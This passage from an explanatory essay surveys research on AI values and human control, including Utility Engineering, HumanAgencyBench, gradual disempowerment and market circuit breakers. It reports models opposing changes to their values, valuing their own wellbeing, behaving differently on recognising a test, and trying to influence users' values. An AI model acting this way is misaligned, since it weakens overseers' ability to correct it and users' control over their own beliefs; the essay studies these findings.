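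OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on forbidding models to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. A model that followed the Model Spec perfectly would have no reason of its own to push people aside. But it might still help a company do so in pursuit of the company's goals, if the Model Spec's other rules allowed it.

Both documents describe what developers want, but training may produce something else. In the experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to attempt blackmail partly because it recognised that the situation was a test.

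### Ten lives for one

In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what models value. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or another, and asked which they preferred. They looked for a set of scores, one for each outcome, that would predict these choices. If a model's answers were arbitrary, no set of scores would predict them well. The scores predicted larger models' choices better, which suggests that larger models have more consistent preferences.

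The researchers also varied the numbers in the questions to estimate how much of one thing a model would exchange for another. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, seemed willing to give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to anyone changing their values. If a powerful system acted on that preference, people might be unable to correct its other values.

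Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned this kind of measurement in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025). They found that models' stated preferences can change considerably with how they are asked. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose one of two options. When Khan and colleagues let it treat the options as equal, it usually did. A person forced to choose between saving a Japanese stranger and an American one might also show a slight bias they would never act on.

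Evidence of how models treat people in ordinary conversations would be more useful. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues tested this in "HumanAgencyBench" (2025), for example by checking whether models left important decisions to users and avoided trying to change their values. They found that models gave low to moderate support to people's control over their own lives. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the most likely to try to influence users' values, an important weakness that a single score would have hidden.

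People also give up control voluntarily. For "Who's in Charge?" (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could seriously distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the person's view of reality, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions, for instance when someone let Claude write a message to a partner and sent it unchanged. The researchers could rarely confirm that anyone came to harm. But users tended to rate such conversations more favourably than others, so training models to please users might make the problem worse.

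### Nobody has to be hostile

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI tried to take it from them. They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI became better and cheaper in these roles, institutions would have a reason to rely on people less, and people would have less to bargain with. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend little on their citizens' taxes and give them little say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same, and those companies could use their wealth to influence its laws.

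The speed of machines would add to the pressure. Suppose two shipping firms each have to make 100 decisions in a row, and a machine takes a minute over each. One firm acts on the machine's decisions immediately and finishes in under two hours. The other waits a day for a manager to approve each one and finishes in just over three months. It will lose its customers even if the manager improves every decision. The machine may be willing to wait for her, but the firm's owners can't let it. The software company described earlier was under much less pressure and still reduced human review.

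The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this would happen if developers learned to make each AI system do what its user wants without making it much less capable. People could then have their own AI systems warn them, negotiate for them and manage their property, so they wouldn't need to be fast themselves. Someone with a good investment manager can make money in a market where programs trade thousands of times a second, even if she checks her account only once a year. Greenblatt worries more that a small group of people would use AI to seize power.

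His objection is strongest for people who own something. An investment manager is no use to someone with nothing to invest, and people who lost their wages might also lose the political influence needed to get a share of the machines' profits. Owners would need protection too, because their property depends on laws and courts that might come to rely on AI. But Kulveit and colleagues give no firm estimate of how strong the competition would be, which matters a great deal. If AI made firms enormously profitable, they could accept some delay for the sake of their owners and customers, provided their rivals had to accept it too.

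Stock markets already have a rule of this kind. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below its previous closing value before 3:25 p.m., all US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. The pause is very long for a trading program, but it gives people a chance to find out what is going on. No trader can gain by ignoring it, because every exchange stops at once.

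The rule works because the exchanges share a regulator and could agree the details with it long before prices fell. Two countries with automated weapons have no such regulator. Each might want its generals to have 15 minutes to think, but neither could safely wait unless it was confident that the other side's weapons would wait too.
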